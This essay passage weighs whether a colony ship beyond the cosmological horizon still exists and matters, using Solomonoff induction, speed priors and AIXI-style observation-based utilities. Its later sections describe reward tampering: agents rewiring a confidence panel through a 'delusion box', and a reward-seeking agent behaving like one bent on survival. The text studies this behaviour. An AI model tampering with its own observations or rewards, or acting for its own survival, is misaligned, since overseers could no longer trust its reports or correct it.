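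The 93.8 percent is the probability of a negative floor if this model is right, not the probability that our universe will collapse. It depends on what the team assumed before looking at the data. The fit used the older supernova catalogue, from before the recalibration that weakened the case for changing dark energy. It also assumed that the field started at rest, and the best-fitting solution needs the field to start extremely close to the top of the hill, which nobody has explained.

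The range of valley positions that the team allowed matters even more. The floor's depth below the hilltop grows with the square of the distance between them. The team allowed distances from 0.00001 to 100 in the natural units of gravity and gave each factor of ten equal weight. The data rule out the short distances but set no upper limit. Nearly all the solutions at long distances have negative floors, so a maximum below 100 would have reduced the 93.8 percent with the same data.

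The best-fitting solution has a positive floor. Its *w* today is about −0.14, too high for the expansion to be accelerating now. In this solution, acceleration will resume once the field has settled and matter has thinned out, so we have an event horizon. Contact with distant colonies could therefore still end for good even if Lee's group were right that acceleration has stopped. If the floor is negative, the fit gives no date for the collapse, as Gialamas points out, so we can't use it to work out which colonies would get a message home in time.

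### Why no measurement can show that contact has ended

The integral depends on every future value of the scale factor, but observers only have data about the past. Imagine two universes with identical histories until the farther ship lands. After that, dark energy stays constant in one and thins out like matter in the other. In the first universe, the colonists crossed home's event horizon billions of years before landing, while in the second, home has no event horizon. As they prepare to land, the colonists cannot tell which universe they are in, even with better instruments, because the two differ only in what happens afterwards.

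"Out of contact for ever" is therefore a prediction of a model. If people at home received a message that the colonists sent after the supposed cutoff, they would know the prediction was wrong, but no period of silence could prove it right.

The founders can weigh these futures by probability. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that dark energy will stay constant and a 10 percent chance that it will fade away. If they are sure that the farther colony will succeed and keep transmitting, there is a 10 percent chance that home will eventually hear from it. For founders who care only about what home observes, the colony's value then depends on the latest estimate of *w*, which is a strange basis for valuing a colony. Founders who care about the colonists themselves can ignore that estimate when valuing the colony, unless the behavior of dark energy affects how long or how well the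 colonists live.

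## Reasons to believe that anything exists out there

The founders calculated that the colony had a 30 percent chance of success. They assumed that the ship goes on existing once it is out of contact, which nobody at home can check. Yudkowsky's argument for this assumption starts from testable physical laws.

### From tested laws to an unseen ship

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* argues that a ship still exists after it crosses the horizon. Nearby experiments support general laws, such as the conservation of energy, and these laws make no exception for things that can no longer send us a signal. Anyone who thinks the ship vanishes has to add a law that matter is destroyed at the horizon, and no observation supports such a law.

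A law that deleted things when they crossed the cosmological event horizon would be strange, because it would have to depend on one particular observer's horizon and on the universe's entire future expansion. If it deleted things too early, people at home would notice that messages had failed to arrive.

Yudkowsky calls the ship an implied invisible, meaning something unobservable whose existence follows from laws we have tested. An additional invisible is something unobservable that those laws do not imply, so we would have to believe in it separately. Suppose someone thinks the photon hit a speck of dust on its way into the void, with no reason to expect dust there. Yudkowsky would leave that belief at its prior probability. *The Fabric of Real Things* gives another example, the claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake one day in 2003. No experiment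 can test this claim, but Yudkowsky considers it meaningful and false.

An implied invisible can be uncertain. The colony's founders know how reliable the ship is and roughly what awaits it. Combined with the laws of physics, this knowledge implies a 30 percent chance that the colony flourishes. Someone who thinks aliens secretly rescue every failing colony is adding an assumption that neither this knowledge nor the laws imply.

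### What a deletion rule costs

To put a number on how unlikely the extra law is, we need a measure of simplicity. One comes from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the observations made so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the total weight of the data *x* as

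M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits and the sum runs over all programs that produce *x*. Predictions come from these programs in proportion to their weights. No computer can calculate M exactly, so it serves as an ideal standard.

Only the length of the program counts, not the memory it uses or the time it takes to run. A program that simulates a billion galaxies needs no more laws than one that simulates a single galaxy. Minimum message length, a closely related method, scores a theory by the length of the message needed to convey both the theory and the data. We need to write the equations only once in that message, however many stars obey them.

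Now suppose that the known laws and everything else the program needs take up *L* bits, and that a deletion rule takes 20 more. Bayes's theorem gives the odds of deletion against persistence:

P(deletion | data) / P(persistence | data) = [P(data | deletion) / P(data | persistence)] × 2^(−(*L* + 20)) / 2^(−*L*).

*L* cancels, so the last fraction is 2^(−20), or one in 1,048,576. The fraction in square brackets is exactly 1 because the two models are predictively equivalent for people at home, meaning that both assign the same probabilities to everything those people could observe, whatever they do. No later observation changes the odds, so they remain about one in a million even after a trillion years of silence.

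Twenty bits is a low estimate for the length of a deletion rule, since three letters of ordinary computer text take up 24 bits. If the rule took 100 bits, the odds of deletion would be about one in 10³⁰.

A one-in-a-million chance that the ship is deleted lowers the founders' expected utility of launching from 20 to 19.99997. Launching stays worthwhile as long as deletion is less than twice as likely as persistence, so an objection would have to raise the odds of deletion by a factor of about two million to change their decision.

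In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll (2018) compares general relativity with a version in which gravity becomes repulsive in 2100. Both theories fit all the evidence so far, yet any sensible scientist considers the second far less likely. People will be able to test the second theory in 2100, but nobody on our side of the horizon can ever test the theory that things stop existing when they cross it.

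Carroll also notes that we can rightly change our confidence in a theory without new data, by understanding it better. Einstein's confidence in general relativity grew when he calculated that it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Likewise, the odds of deletion could change if someone found a shorter way to write the rule. They could also change if new evidence overturned the laws both models are based on.

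### Starting data and programming languages

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that simulating your surroundings takes the position of every quark as well as the laws, and that those positions are as much a part of the program as the laws are. Another commenter replied that data does count against a model, in its most compressed form, but that the memory a program uses while running does not. Yudkowsky accepts that exact starting positions count against a model if its predictions depend on them.

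This matters less than it seems. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that a program for the whole universe may be shorter than one for Earth alone, because the universe began in a simpler state. Both of our models also need the same starting data, including whatever led to the building of the ship, so those bits cancel when we compare the models, as do the bits for the laws.

The program also has to locate the observer whose data it predicts, which may take many bits. Both models need these bits, but the deletion rule can reuse the observer's location to specify whose horizon counts, so it adds fewer bits than it first appears to.

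*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a very short program that runs all possible programs in turn and so computes every computable universe, including ours. One commenter asked whether extra universes, like extra galaxies, just take more memory rather than a longer program. But Solomonoff induction needs a program whose output begins with our own observations. Picking these out from the output of all the other programs takes extra bits, which cancel the apparent reduction in program length.

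The choice of programming language causes more trouble. As Filan and colleagues explain, a universal machine can run a program written for any other machine if we first give it a fixed description of that machine. Changing the language therefore changes the length of the shortest program for any output by at most a fixed number of bits. When theories make different predictions, enough data will eventually outweigh that difference. Here both models predict the same observations at home, so the choice of language can permanently favour one of them. For example, deletion is the simpler model in a language where things vanish at home's horizon unless extra code preserves them.

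We can reply that such a language is contrived. Carroll's example deliberately resembles "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Someone who treats "grue" as a basic word can describe a sudden change of colour briefly. We would still ask why their vocabulary includes that date, and we can ask the same about a language that includes home's horizon. The colonists could just as well adopt a language that deletes Earth. This is a good reason to reject the language, but it is a judgment about what is reasonable and does not follow from the mathematics.

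### Charging for memory and time

Some people doubt that memory and running time should be ignored. One commenter suggested a penalty that grows extremely slowly with memory, which could decide close cases but would not overcome a 20-bit difference.

Schmidhuber's speed prior is a more serious threat. It rests on the idea that a machine computes our universe and probably has limited resources. The total probability of everything that takes longer than a time *t* to compute is at most inversely proportional to *t*. Filan and colleagues propose a variant in which a program has the weight

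2^(−|*p*|) / *t*,

where *t* is the time the program takes to produce the data. In Schmidhuber's original the weight is roughly 2^(−2|*p*|) / *t*, so extra length costs twice as many bits. A 20-bit deletion rule therefore breaks even if it cuts the running time by a factor of about a million in the variant, or about a trillion in the original.

Suppose the ordinary program simulates everything that will ever be visible from home, out to 62.9 billion light years, and its running time is proportional to the volume it simulates. The deleting program drops each region as it passes beyond home's event horizon. Today it still has to simulate everything within 16.5 billion light years, which is 1.8 percent of the full volume, and in the past it had to simulate more. So far, deletion has therefore cut the running time by less than a factor of 55, which makes up for fewer than six of the 20 bits.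 Even in the variant, persistence remains more than 18,000 times as likely as deletion.

The saving grows as more galaxies go out of contact, and on these assumptions it reaches a factor of a million after roughly two million billion years. People at home who used the variant would then start to think that distant colonies had probably vanished, without having seen any evidence of it.

The speed prior can count heavily against very distant strangers while barely affecting the colonists, because a program can from the beginning leave out strangers whose light will never reach home. If the universe is slightly more than a hundred times as wide as the region that will ever be visible from home, leaving out the rest cuts the computation by a factor of more than a million.

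For founders who adopt the speed prior, though, the universe ending too soon is a bigger worry than deletion. Schmidhuber infers that the universe has a chance of at most about 2^(−*n*) of lasting 2^*n* times as long as it has so far. By this rule, it has at most a 46 percent chance of lasting until the farther ship lands, when the universe would be 2.15 times its present age, and at most about a 1.3 percent chance of lasting for the colony's first trillion years. Schmidhuber's earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives infinite futures a probability of zero.

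Schmidhuber also predicts that large quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take too much computation. Engineers can test this prediction, but they can't test deletion. Founders who don't believe these predictions have little reason to apply the speed prior to the ship alone. We also have no direct evidence for the speed prior's starting assumption that some machine with limited resources is computing us.

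### Whether existing means interacting

Other critics object to the question itself. The commenter who called existence a relation argued that the distant photon no longer belongs to "the set closed under interaction" that includes Yudkowsky. But a set closed under interaction contains everything its members interact with. Home interacted with the ship, and the ship will interact with the colony, so the set that contains home also contains the colonists. To exclude them, the commenter has to count only what can still affect home.

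That narrower definition handles one-way contact badly. Suppose people at home send the farther colony the design of a vaccine while their messages can still reach it. Under that definition, the colonists whose lives the vaccine saves do not exist relative to the people who sent the design.

Even if we accept the commenter's use of the word "exist", the founders can still ask whether there will be people in that galaxy who exist relative to one another. The commenter dismissed the photon's existence relative to other things as undefined and irrelevant. But to call the colonists' existence relative to one another irrelevant is to make a claim about what matters, which a definition of existence cannot establish.

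*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a 2020 reply to Yudkowsky, argues more radically that saying something "really exists" means nothing beyond the experiences we should expect. On this view, the ship neither persists nor vanishes, because it is only part of a model we use to make predictions. According to the post, the belief that our equations describe the universe is more complicated than the belief that they describe our expectations.

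Solomonoff induction cannot settle this disagreement, because the program that predicts the founders' observations has the same length whether they take it to describe a world or use it only to calculate. *Law without law* (2017) builds a theory from the states of an observer, without assuming an external world at the outset. Its only postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts future observations.

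Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only for people who already believe that their best model describes a real world, as nearly everyone does when thinking about their neighbours. The reply admits that altruism is hard to explain on its view, but notes that this is equally true of altruism toward people nearby, whose inner experiences no one else can observe either. It suggests that ordinary altruism probably survives anyway, in which case altruism toward the colonists should too.

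### The dispute over testability in cosmology

Physicists have a similar dispute about the multiverse, a collection of unobservable regions where conditions, and perhaps the local laws of physics, differ from ours. Many critics cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation could prove it wrong.

Carroll thinks this confuses theories that make no definite claim with theories whose claims we cannot check. The multiverse is the second kind, because we can imagine looking beyond our horizon but can never do it. It might still be true, and whether it is true affects how physicists should explain things they do observe, such as the small size of the cosmological constant. Carroll concludes that physicists have to assign it a probability like any other hypothesis.

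People at home can also imagine that the ship still exists, but they can't check. The passengers can check by looking around, so their case is easier than that of spacetimes no observer can tell apart. But Carroll's reason for taking the multiverse seriously, that it may help explain what we observe, doesn't apply to the colonists, because their survival explains nothing that people at home observe. The reason to believe the colonists exist is that physical laws imply it.

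The cosmologist George Ellis, a prominent critic of the multiverse, argues in Scientific American's *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?* that science needs "some kind of causal contact" with whatever it proposes. He allows the contact to be indirect, and would accept something unobservable if it were essential to explaining what we have verified. No such explanation requires the colonists, but the founders did have causal contact with the ship.

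Ellis accepts that many regions like ours, with the same laws, lie beyond what we can see, but he objects to claims that there are regions with different physics. *Multiverses and physical cosmology*, which he wrote with two colleagues, says that belief in a multiverse would be reasonable if its existence followed more or less inevitably from well-established laws. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) defends the multiverse on much the same grounds, as a prediction of theories that we can in principle falsify. But *Multiverses and physical cosmology* points out that nobody has tested the physics that would produce a multiverse. We have better grounds for believing that the colonists exist, because every voyage close to home tests the physics that keeps a ship in existence.

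In *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, Ellis describes horizons as absolute limits on what we can test. He means the visual horizon, which is set by the most distant matter whose light has reached us. Both ships are heading for galaxies well inside it.

In *Many Universes?*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2002) starts with galaxies too faint for present telescopes, then moves to galaxies whose light has not reached us yet, galaxies whose light never will because the universe's expansion is accelerating, and finally universes from other big bangs. He argues that none of these steps changes whether the things in question are real. The step to galaxies we will never see is convincing, because whether their light ever reaches us could depend on how dark energy behaves in the future, and it would be odd if that settled whether they exist now. The step to other big bangs is weaker, since no tested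 law implies them, but belief in the colonists does not require that step.

Ellis and Yudkowsky also apply Occam's razor, the rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity, in different ways. Ellis objects that the multiverse explains one universe with a huge, perhaps infinite, number of unobservable things. Yudkowsky applies the razor to the number of laws instead, and notes that a rule against large numbers of things would have misled us each time the universe turned out to be bigger than people had thought. As an example, Schmidhuber says we all believe that apples fall on planets in other galaxies, though nobody can check, because a theory with separate laws for those apples would be more complicated.

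An exchange of letters in *Inference*'s *Business as Usual* (2017) raises a point that matters more for the colony. The physicist Daniel Harlow argues that nobody has seen a quark either, and that testing some of a theory's predictions is enough. Ellis replies that physicists can repeat experiments on a type of particle, while a claim about what lies in one distant region is more like geography.

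Repeated tests can make us very confident that ships do not vanish, but much less confident that this crew survived the crossing, found water and avoided a civil war. The founders' 30 percent figure, a claim about geography, is far more likely to be wrong than the assumption that the ship persists, and nobody at home can correct it once the ship is out of contact.

Allowing for deletion barely changes that 30 percent. The expected-utility formula also needs a utility, which this probability doesn't determine. Some founders might accept the same physics and probability but give the colonists' lives no weight. They can keep the ship at home without being wrong about what exists.

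## Utility that rests on one observer's own predictions

Founders might give the colonists' lives no weight because they value only what people at home will observe. Such founders can believe that the colony exists and estimate its chances as well as anyone, but it affects their choices only through the signals it sends back. Computer scientists have studied observation-based utility in detail because the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent uses it.

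### How AIXI values a policy

That model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation that includes a numerical reward. Its environment is unknown, so it considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight, much as Solomonoff induction does. A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history of actions and observations, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hutter's exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, ranks the intelligence of policies by their expected reward.

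An agent could also value other things in its history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward with a utility function *u* that gives a number to each possible history *h*. If all histories have the same finite length, the value of a policy *π* under a world-model *ν* is

V(*π*, *ν*) = Σ P(*h* | *π*, *ν*) × *u*(*h*),

where the sum runs over all histories. This is the founders' expected-utility formula with histories in place of outcomes. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, uses a stricter version in which the only input to *u* is the complete sequence of perceptions. The paper also shows that if *u* has no bounds, then under mostly plausible assumptions no policy has a defined expected utility.

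For the colony, we can treat home as a single observer that lasts as long as signals keep arriving. A founder with an ordinary lifespan would see only the shipyard, the launch and a few decades of the voyage, even with the nearer colony.

### Why a thriving colony and a vanished one score alike

Suppose two world-models are predictively equivalent for home, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to all its observations, whatever it does. Then every policy has the same value in both.

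To prove this, write a history as *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂ … *a*ₙ*o*ₙ, where each *a* is an action and each *o* the observation that follows it. Its probability is

P(*h* | *π*, *ν*) = [*π*(*a*₁) × *π*(*a*₂ | *a*₁*o*₁) × …] × *ν*(*o*₁ … *o*ₙ | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ).

The part in square brackets is the probability that the policy picks these actions, given what home has observed at each step. It does not depend on the world-model. The last factor is the model's probability for these observations if home takes these actions. By definition, this factor is the same for two predictively equivalent models, so every history has the same probability in both. Multiplying each probability by *u*(*h*) and adding up therefore gives the same total. For histories that never end, the sum becomes an integral, but the result still holds because the probabilities of all the finite beginnings determine the other probabilities,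 as Wyeth and Hutter show.

Two models describe the ship bound for the galaxy 10 billion light years away. In one, the colonists land and flourish. In the other, the ship stops existing when it crosses home's horizon. Home receives the same light in both, so if watching the launch and following the ship is worth *v* units to home, launching is worth *v* − 10 in both. The 100 units for a flourishing colony are not counted, so home launches the ship only if *v* is greater than 10.

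Founders who value only the observations made at home also have no reason to care which model is true. Being sure that the ship would be deleted would not change their decision about launching it, whereas founders who value the colonists would then keep it in dock.

The same reasoning applies to actions whose effects differ only where home cannot see them. Home could send the farther colony a vaccine design, but sending it takes energy and nobody at home would ever observe the benefit, so home does better by staying silent. A message that shut off the colony's air supply would score the same as the vaccine design if sending it took the same energy. Home has some reason to help the nearer colony, whose first 14.3 billion years it can watch, but no reason to prevent a disaster there after that.

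Even the colony's visible years can count unequally. Suppose an observer at home gets one unit of reward for each year spent seeing the colony do well. Because cosmic expansion makes the colony appear in slow motion, the observer spends 1.8 years watching its landing year and 54 years watching a single year when the colony is 14 billion years old. Without discounting, the later year counts thirty times as much, even if the colonists are no happier in it.

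### Last signals and launch records

Founders who dislike these results might look for an observation to stand in for the colonists' lives, such as the last news home receives. That does not help with the farther colony, which never gets any news home. With the nearer colony it rewards the wrong thing, because the crew could load a transmitter with billions of cheerful recorded greetings before leaving, and these would count as much as greetings from living people.

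Home can never tell that a greeting is the last, which also creates a mathematical difficulty. Wyeth and Hutter need the utility function to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Roughly, this means that a long enough beginning of any history fixes its utility as precisely as we like. A function that depends on the content of the last greeting is not continuous, because a later greeting could always reverse the score. In their example of what can go wrong without continuity, an agent earns 1 − 1/*t* if it first acts at step *t*. It should act eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. Discounting late greetings would solve this, but the last greeting arrives more than 400 billion years from now and would then count for almost nothing.

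The founders could instead value the launch record, which is complete on the day the ship leaves. It would show a sound ship, a trained crew and a promising destination. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers some support for this. If a fixed policy reliably does a task, a reward function can reward the agent only while its history matches that policy, so the agent gains nothing by faking what it sees. But the paper notes that it would usually be easier to program the policy directly.

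Someone still has to decide which launches deserve a high score, and a sound ship is preferable to a painted shell because of what happens to the passengers. Suppose a telescope finds poison in the destination's water shortly before launch. A planner maximizing a function that scores only the quality of the ship and crew would send the colonists anyway. To get every such case right, the function has to score each history by the colonists' prospects given that history.

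Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes how to build such a function. The agent infers a model *q* from its history, and the model gives a probability to each way *z* that the unobserved parts of the world might have gone. The utility of the history is then

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *U*(*h*, *z*).

In Hibbard's example, his dogs are out of sight. Hibbard hears nothing, infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and counts them as reasonably happy. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, similarly convert a person's utility function over states of the world into one over an agent's observed histories.

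With this method, a history that includes the launch scores 20, as in the founders' original calculation, if ships persist in their model. If ships vanish at the horizon in their model, the same history scores −10. The equivalence result does not rule this out, because it assumes the same *u* for both models, and here *u* changes with the model. The input is still formally a history, but the score now comes from latent variables. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued that a utility function limited to a sensory channel is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it".

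### Confidence and the delusion box

Home might value its own confidence that the colony is thriving. Suppose a panel displays this confidence as a probability, calculated from everything home has received. After the farther ship leaves, the panel reads 30 percent and stays there, because no sign of success or failure ever arrives. If home's utility is the number on the panel, the easiest way to increase it is to rewire the panel.

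Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse this kind of self-deception using what they call a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. Let *p* be the agent's probability that its world contains such a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that uses the box can expect at least *p*, because a working box supplies the maximum reward of 1. An agent that leaves the box alone can expect at most *p* × *r̄* + (1 − *p*), which generously assumes a perfect score if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

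*p* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

With the panel at 30 percent, *r̄* is 0.3, so home will cheat once it is about 59 percent sure that it can. If we drop the generous assumption and say that honesty earns 0.3 whether or not a box exists, home will cheat once it is 30 percent sure. Home built the panel, so it can be almost certain that rewiring will work.

An agent whose goal is to receive a particular observation, such as a greeting from the colony, may use the box even sooner. Ring and Orseau analyse a version in which each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If a real greeting takes ten steps longer than a fake one, the agent will use the box once it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 1,024. They argue that an agent that values correct predictions will also use the box, to give itself a sequence of observations that is easy to predict.

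Of the four agents they study, only the one that values knowledge does not keep using the box, because it learns little about the outside world from observations it has written itself. But this agent would still launch the ship only for what it could learn, so its avoidance of self-deception does not help colonists who are out of contact.

When Ring and Orseau also allow the environment to destroy the agent, they find that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. If home behaved this way, it would set the panel to 100 percent and spend its resources guarding it.

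Home cannot expect to raise its score by deceiving itself if the score is the probability that an accurate model would assign, taking the rewiring into account. Such a model would treat the new readings as fake. This is close to what Hibbard recommends for preventing delusion. But the score then depends on the colony as the model represents it, and home's feeling of confidence has no value of its own.

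Beliefs that serve only to predict observations may not represent the colony at all. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards based on an agent's belief state, a summary of its history that it uses for prediction and that cannot contain more information than the history itself. If the agent learned to form this summary by predicting observations, it has reason to track a task only if some possible future observation would reveal how the task is going. Past the cutoff, the agent could drop the colonists from its beliefs without making any of its predictions worse.

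Self-deception is easier to prevent when the thing being valued is nearby. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate and gets a reward whenever a human observer sees one there. The agent might use a fake, but the observer could pick it up and cut it open. If a colony is out of contact, people at home cannot get a reliable signal about it.

### When dark energy sets the value of a life

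If only home's observations matter, the value of the colonists' lives depends on *w*, dark energy's pressure divided by its energy density. If *w* is constant, a colony 10 billion light years away can report its landing only when *w* is above about −0.88. If *w* is −0.89, home never sees the colony, so the colonists' lives count for nothing. If *w* is −0.8, home can see the colony's first 10.6 billion years. If *w* is −1/3, observers never have a future horizon, as *String Theory and Quintessence* explains, so home eventually sees every year of the colony's history.

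The colonists might live exactly the same lives in all these cases, because dark energy is far too thin to make a noticeable difference to a planet or the people on it. The cases differ in whether the light the colonists give off will ever reach home.

The founders' decision then depends on survey results. Suppose that seeing a flourishing colony is worth 100 units to home, an unseen colony is worth nothing, and watching the launch adds nothing. If *s* is the probability that dark energy will let the light through, launching has an expected utility of

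0.3 × *s* × 100 − 10 = 30*s* − 10.

This is positive only when *s* is above one third. Launching is worth −7 if *s* is 10 percent and 2 if it is 40 percent. Camilleri and colleagues, among others, find signs that *w* changes over time, so new data could easily move the estimate of *s* from one side of one third to the other. For founders who value the colonists' lives, launching is worth 20 whatever *s* is.

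A defender could compare the founders to someone planning a trip to see an eclipse. The trip is worth less if clouds are likely, even though the eclipse will be the same above them. This is a reasonable way to value a spectacle, but the launch was meant to benefit the colonists, and a horizon between them and home does them no harm.

The timing further weakens the comparison. Dark energy might keep its present density until every colonist is dead, then thin out as matter does. Light from the colony would eventually reach the observer, and lives that would otherwise have counted for nothing would turn out to have had value. Whether helping the colonists had been worthwhile would depend on how dark energy behaved after they died.

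Discounting adds another oddity, because it applies to the date when home receives the news. Suppose value halves with every 10 billion years of delay. A good life on landing day in the farther colony, 15.9 billion years from now, would count for about a third of its full value if we discounted by the date it was lived. If dark energy started to thin out that day, the news would take another 53 billion years to reach home, and discounting by the arrival date would reduce the life's value to less than 1 percent.

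### What the view gets right

A utility function based on observations keeps its meaning through any change in physical theory, because the set of possible sequences of observations stays the same. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that an agent may have to replace its account of what the world contains, and that a goal defined in the old terms may then have no clear meaning. If physicists gave up their present ideas about matter, founders who want to receive a greeting would still know what would satisfy them, but founders who value the colonists would need some method of identifying them in the new theory.

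This is an advantage, but the founders get it by leaving the colonists out of the utility function. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory for a related reason: people who build artificial agents care about what the agents do to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

The view is also consistent. An agent that values only its own observations can share all the founders' beliefs about the ship, and nothing it later observes will show that it was wrong to keep the ship at home, so its critics have to object to its values.

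Some people accept these values openly. In an online argument about Yudkowsky's implied invisible, one participant saw no point in believing in things beyond the horizon. An opponent warned that once people could travel between the stars, anyone who thought that distant things vanish might commit murder without believing it was murder, and others would have to stop them. The participant asked in reply why it should matter whether a daughter was alive or dead if her parent could not experience her either way.

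The equivalence result shows that the opponent had reason to worry. Suppose someone hides a bomb on the farther ship, set to explode the day after landing. The explosion would change nothing that home ever observes, so a planner who valued only home's observations would pay nothing to have the bomb removed. But someone who thinks that only experienced differences matter can reject this conclusion, because the bomb greatly changes what the colonists experience.

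## Utility that rests on other observers' predictions

Founders who think only experience matters could count the colonists' observations instead of those made at home. They could also count what a witness nearer the colony sees, or what a visitor would see if one ever came.

### What the colonists observe

Suppose the founders' utility is the sum of a score for each person who ever lives in the colony, and each score depends only on the observations that person receives. If a flourishing colony is again worth 100 units, launching is worth 20, as in the founders' original calculation. The founders would pay to remove the bomb and would send the vaccine design, and a new estimate of *w* would not change the value of a colonist's life. This fixes most of the problems that arose when only home's data counted.

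The delusion box is still a problem, though the colonists are now its victims. The founders could put them in tanks, with implants that supply the sights and sounds of a thriving city. Their observations would match those of people in a real city, so the founders' utility would have to be the same in both cases. Some people accept this because they think how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside.

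But decision theorists use "observations" to mean just data, and a camera on an empty planet could record the same sunsets as a colonist. Founders who want to count the colonist and not the camera must also consider whether anyone has an experience when the data come in.

### A witness between home and the colony

A chain of observers seems to keep the colony's value tied to home, because people at home can see a station part of the way out and the station's crew can see the colony. Suppose the station is 5 billion light years from home and the colony is 10 billion light years away in the same direction. Conformal time runs from 46.4 today to 62.9 in the infinite future, and light takes 5 units to travel from the colony to the station and another 5 to reach home.

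1. As before, the ship lands at 56.4.
2. Light from the landing reaches the station at 56.4 + 5 = 61.4. Light that leaves the colony after 62.9 − 5 = 57.9 never reaches the station.
3. In the dates worked out for the two launches, 56.4 is 15.9 billion years from now and 57.9 is 20.4 billion years from now. The crew can therefore see the colony's first 4.5 billion years.
4. A report from the station also needs 5 units to reach home, so it has to leave before 57.9. The crew does not see the landing until 61.4.

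The crew sees the landing about 41 billion years from now in ordinary time, roughly 21 billion years after its last chance to tell anyone at home. A better relay would not help, because a report sent the moment the colony's light arrives can only travel alongside that light. The light would not get home until conformal time 66.4, and conformal time ends at 62.9. The station's position matters too. The crew of a station equally far from home on the opposite side of the sky, 15 billion light years from the colony, would never see even the landing.

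A witness 1 billion light years from the colony could see its first 32 billion years. Each further tenfold reduction in distance adds only about 40 billion years, because the comoving distance that light can still cover shrinks exponentially. Groups of galaxies lose contact with one another after about 150 billion years, so if the colony lasts a trillion years, nobody outside its group can witness most of its history.

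Ord notes that a chain of causally connected places links any two locations in the universe, even when the two share no past and no future. People at home could in principle pass their concern along such a chain, but they have to decide what to pass on. If they count only what the station's crew observes, a bomb set to explode 5 billion years after the landing does not matter. If they count whatever the crew cares about, and the crew cares about all the colonists, then the later colonists count even though neither the people at home nor the crew will ever see them. In that case, the telescope's observations make no difference to which colonists count.

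Relying on witnesses also distorts the founders' spending. Suppose they can afford either a telescope for the station or a hospital for the colony. On this view, the colonists' lives have no value without the telescope, so the founders should buy it even though patients will die without the hospital.

### Visitors who never come

If we count what someone would see, we might not need a telescope. *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, a chapter of John Stuart Mill's 1865 book on the philosopher William Hamilton, defines matter as a "Permanent Possibility of Sensation". Mill leaves a sheet of white paper on a table and goes into another room. He argues that believing the paper is still there means believing that anyone who went back would see it. These possibilities change even when we are absent, as when corn ripens in an empty field, and other people share them even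 though they do not share our sensations. Mill believes that Calcutta would still exist if all its inhabitants left or died, because a person "suddenly transported to the banks of the Hoogly" would still have the sensations of being there.

A. J. Ayer made a related proposal about meaning in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He required only that we could verify a statement in principle, and gave the example of mountains on the far side of the Moon, which nobody could reach at the time.

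It is hard to say how far "in principle" extends. Ord suggests the edge of the ultimately observable universe, 79.4 billion light years away, a limit that shrinks by about a light year every year. The set of people who could check on any particular colony also changes. If lives had value only while somebody at home could still go and look, lives in the farther colony would lose their value 8.4 billion years from now, when the colony passes out of reach, even though the ship would still be on its way and in perfect order.

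Mill's sudden transport removes the travel problem, but the visitor's arrival could change what the visitor finds. If the colonists have no immunity to the visitor's germs, the visitor would find a dying colony that would have been healthy without the visit. Even an invisible visitor who touched nothing would see streets and smiling faces but could not feel whether the people were happy. To capture their happiness, the visitor would need to have the colonists' own experiences, and would then add nothing that those experiences don't already provide.

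The natural explanation for why a visitor would see streets is that the colonists built some. An encyclopedia entry on Mill from Routledge (2005) similarly argues about matter in general that even if Mill has correctly explained where we get the idea that our sensations have external causes, we may still have good grounds for thinking they do.

### What the founders must already assume

Written out in full, the expected utility of an action *a*, counting everyone's observations, is

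EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × Σ *u*(*h*ᵢ(*w*)).

The outer sum runs over possible outcomes *w*, the inner sum runs over the observers *i* who exist in that outcome, and *h*ᵢ(*w*) is everything that observer *i* observes there. (The formula leaves out the cost of the launch.)

The founders have no data on the farther colony, so to compute the inner sum they must use their world-model to infer how many colonists there will be, when and where they will live, and what will reach their eyes and ears. These are all latent variables. If the founders rely on a witness, they must also infer the position of the station and the state of its telescope. Mill's version also depends on latent variables, because "on the banks of the Hoogly" already picks out a place. The founders can ask what a visitor would see in the colony's main square only if their model contains a colony with a square.

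A utility that rests on other observers' predictions scores a flourishing colony above a vanished one, which a utility based on data collected at home does not. Its inputs are observations, but the founders cannot see them, so from their side the utility is latent-based.

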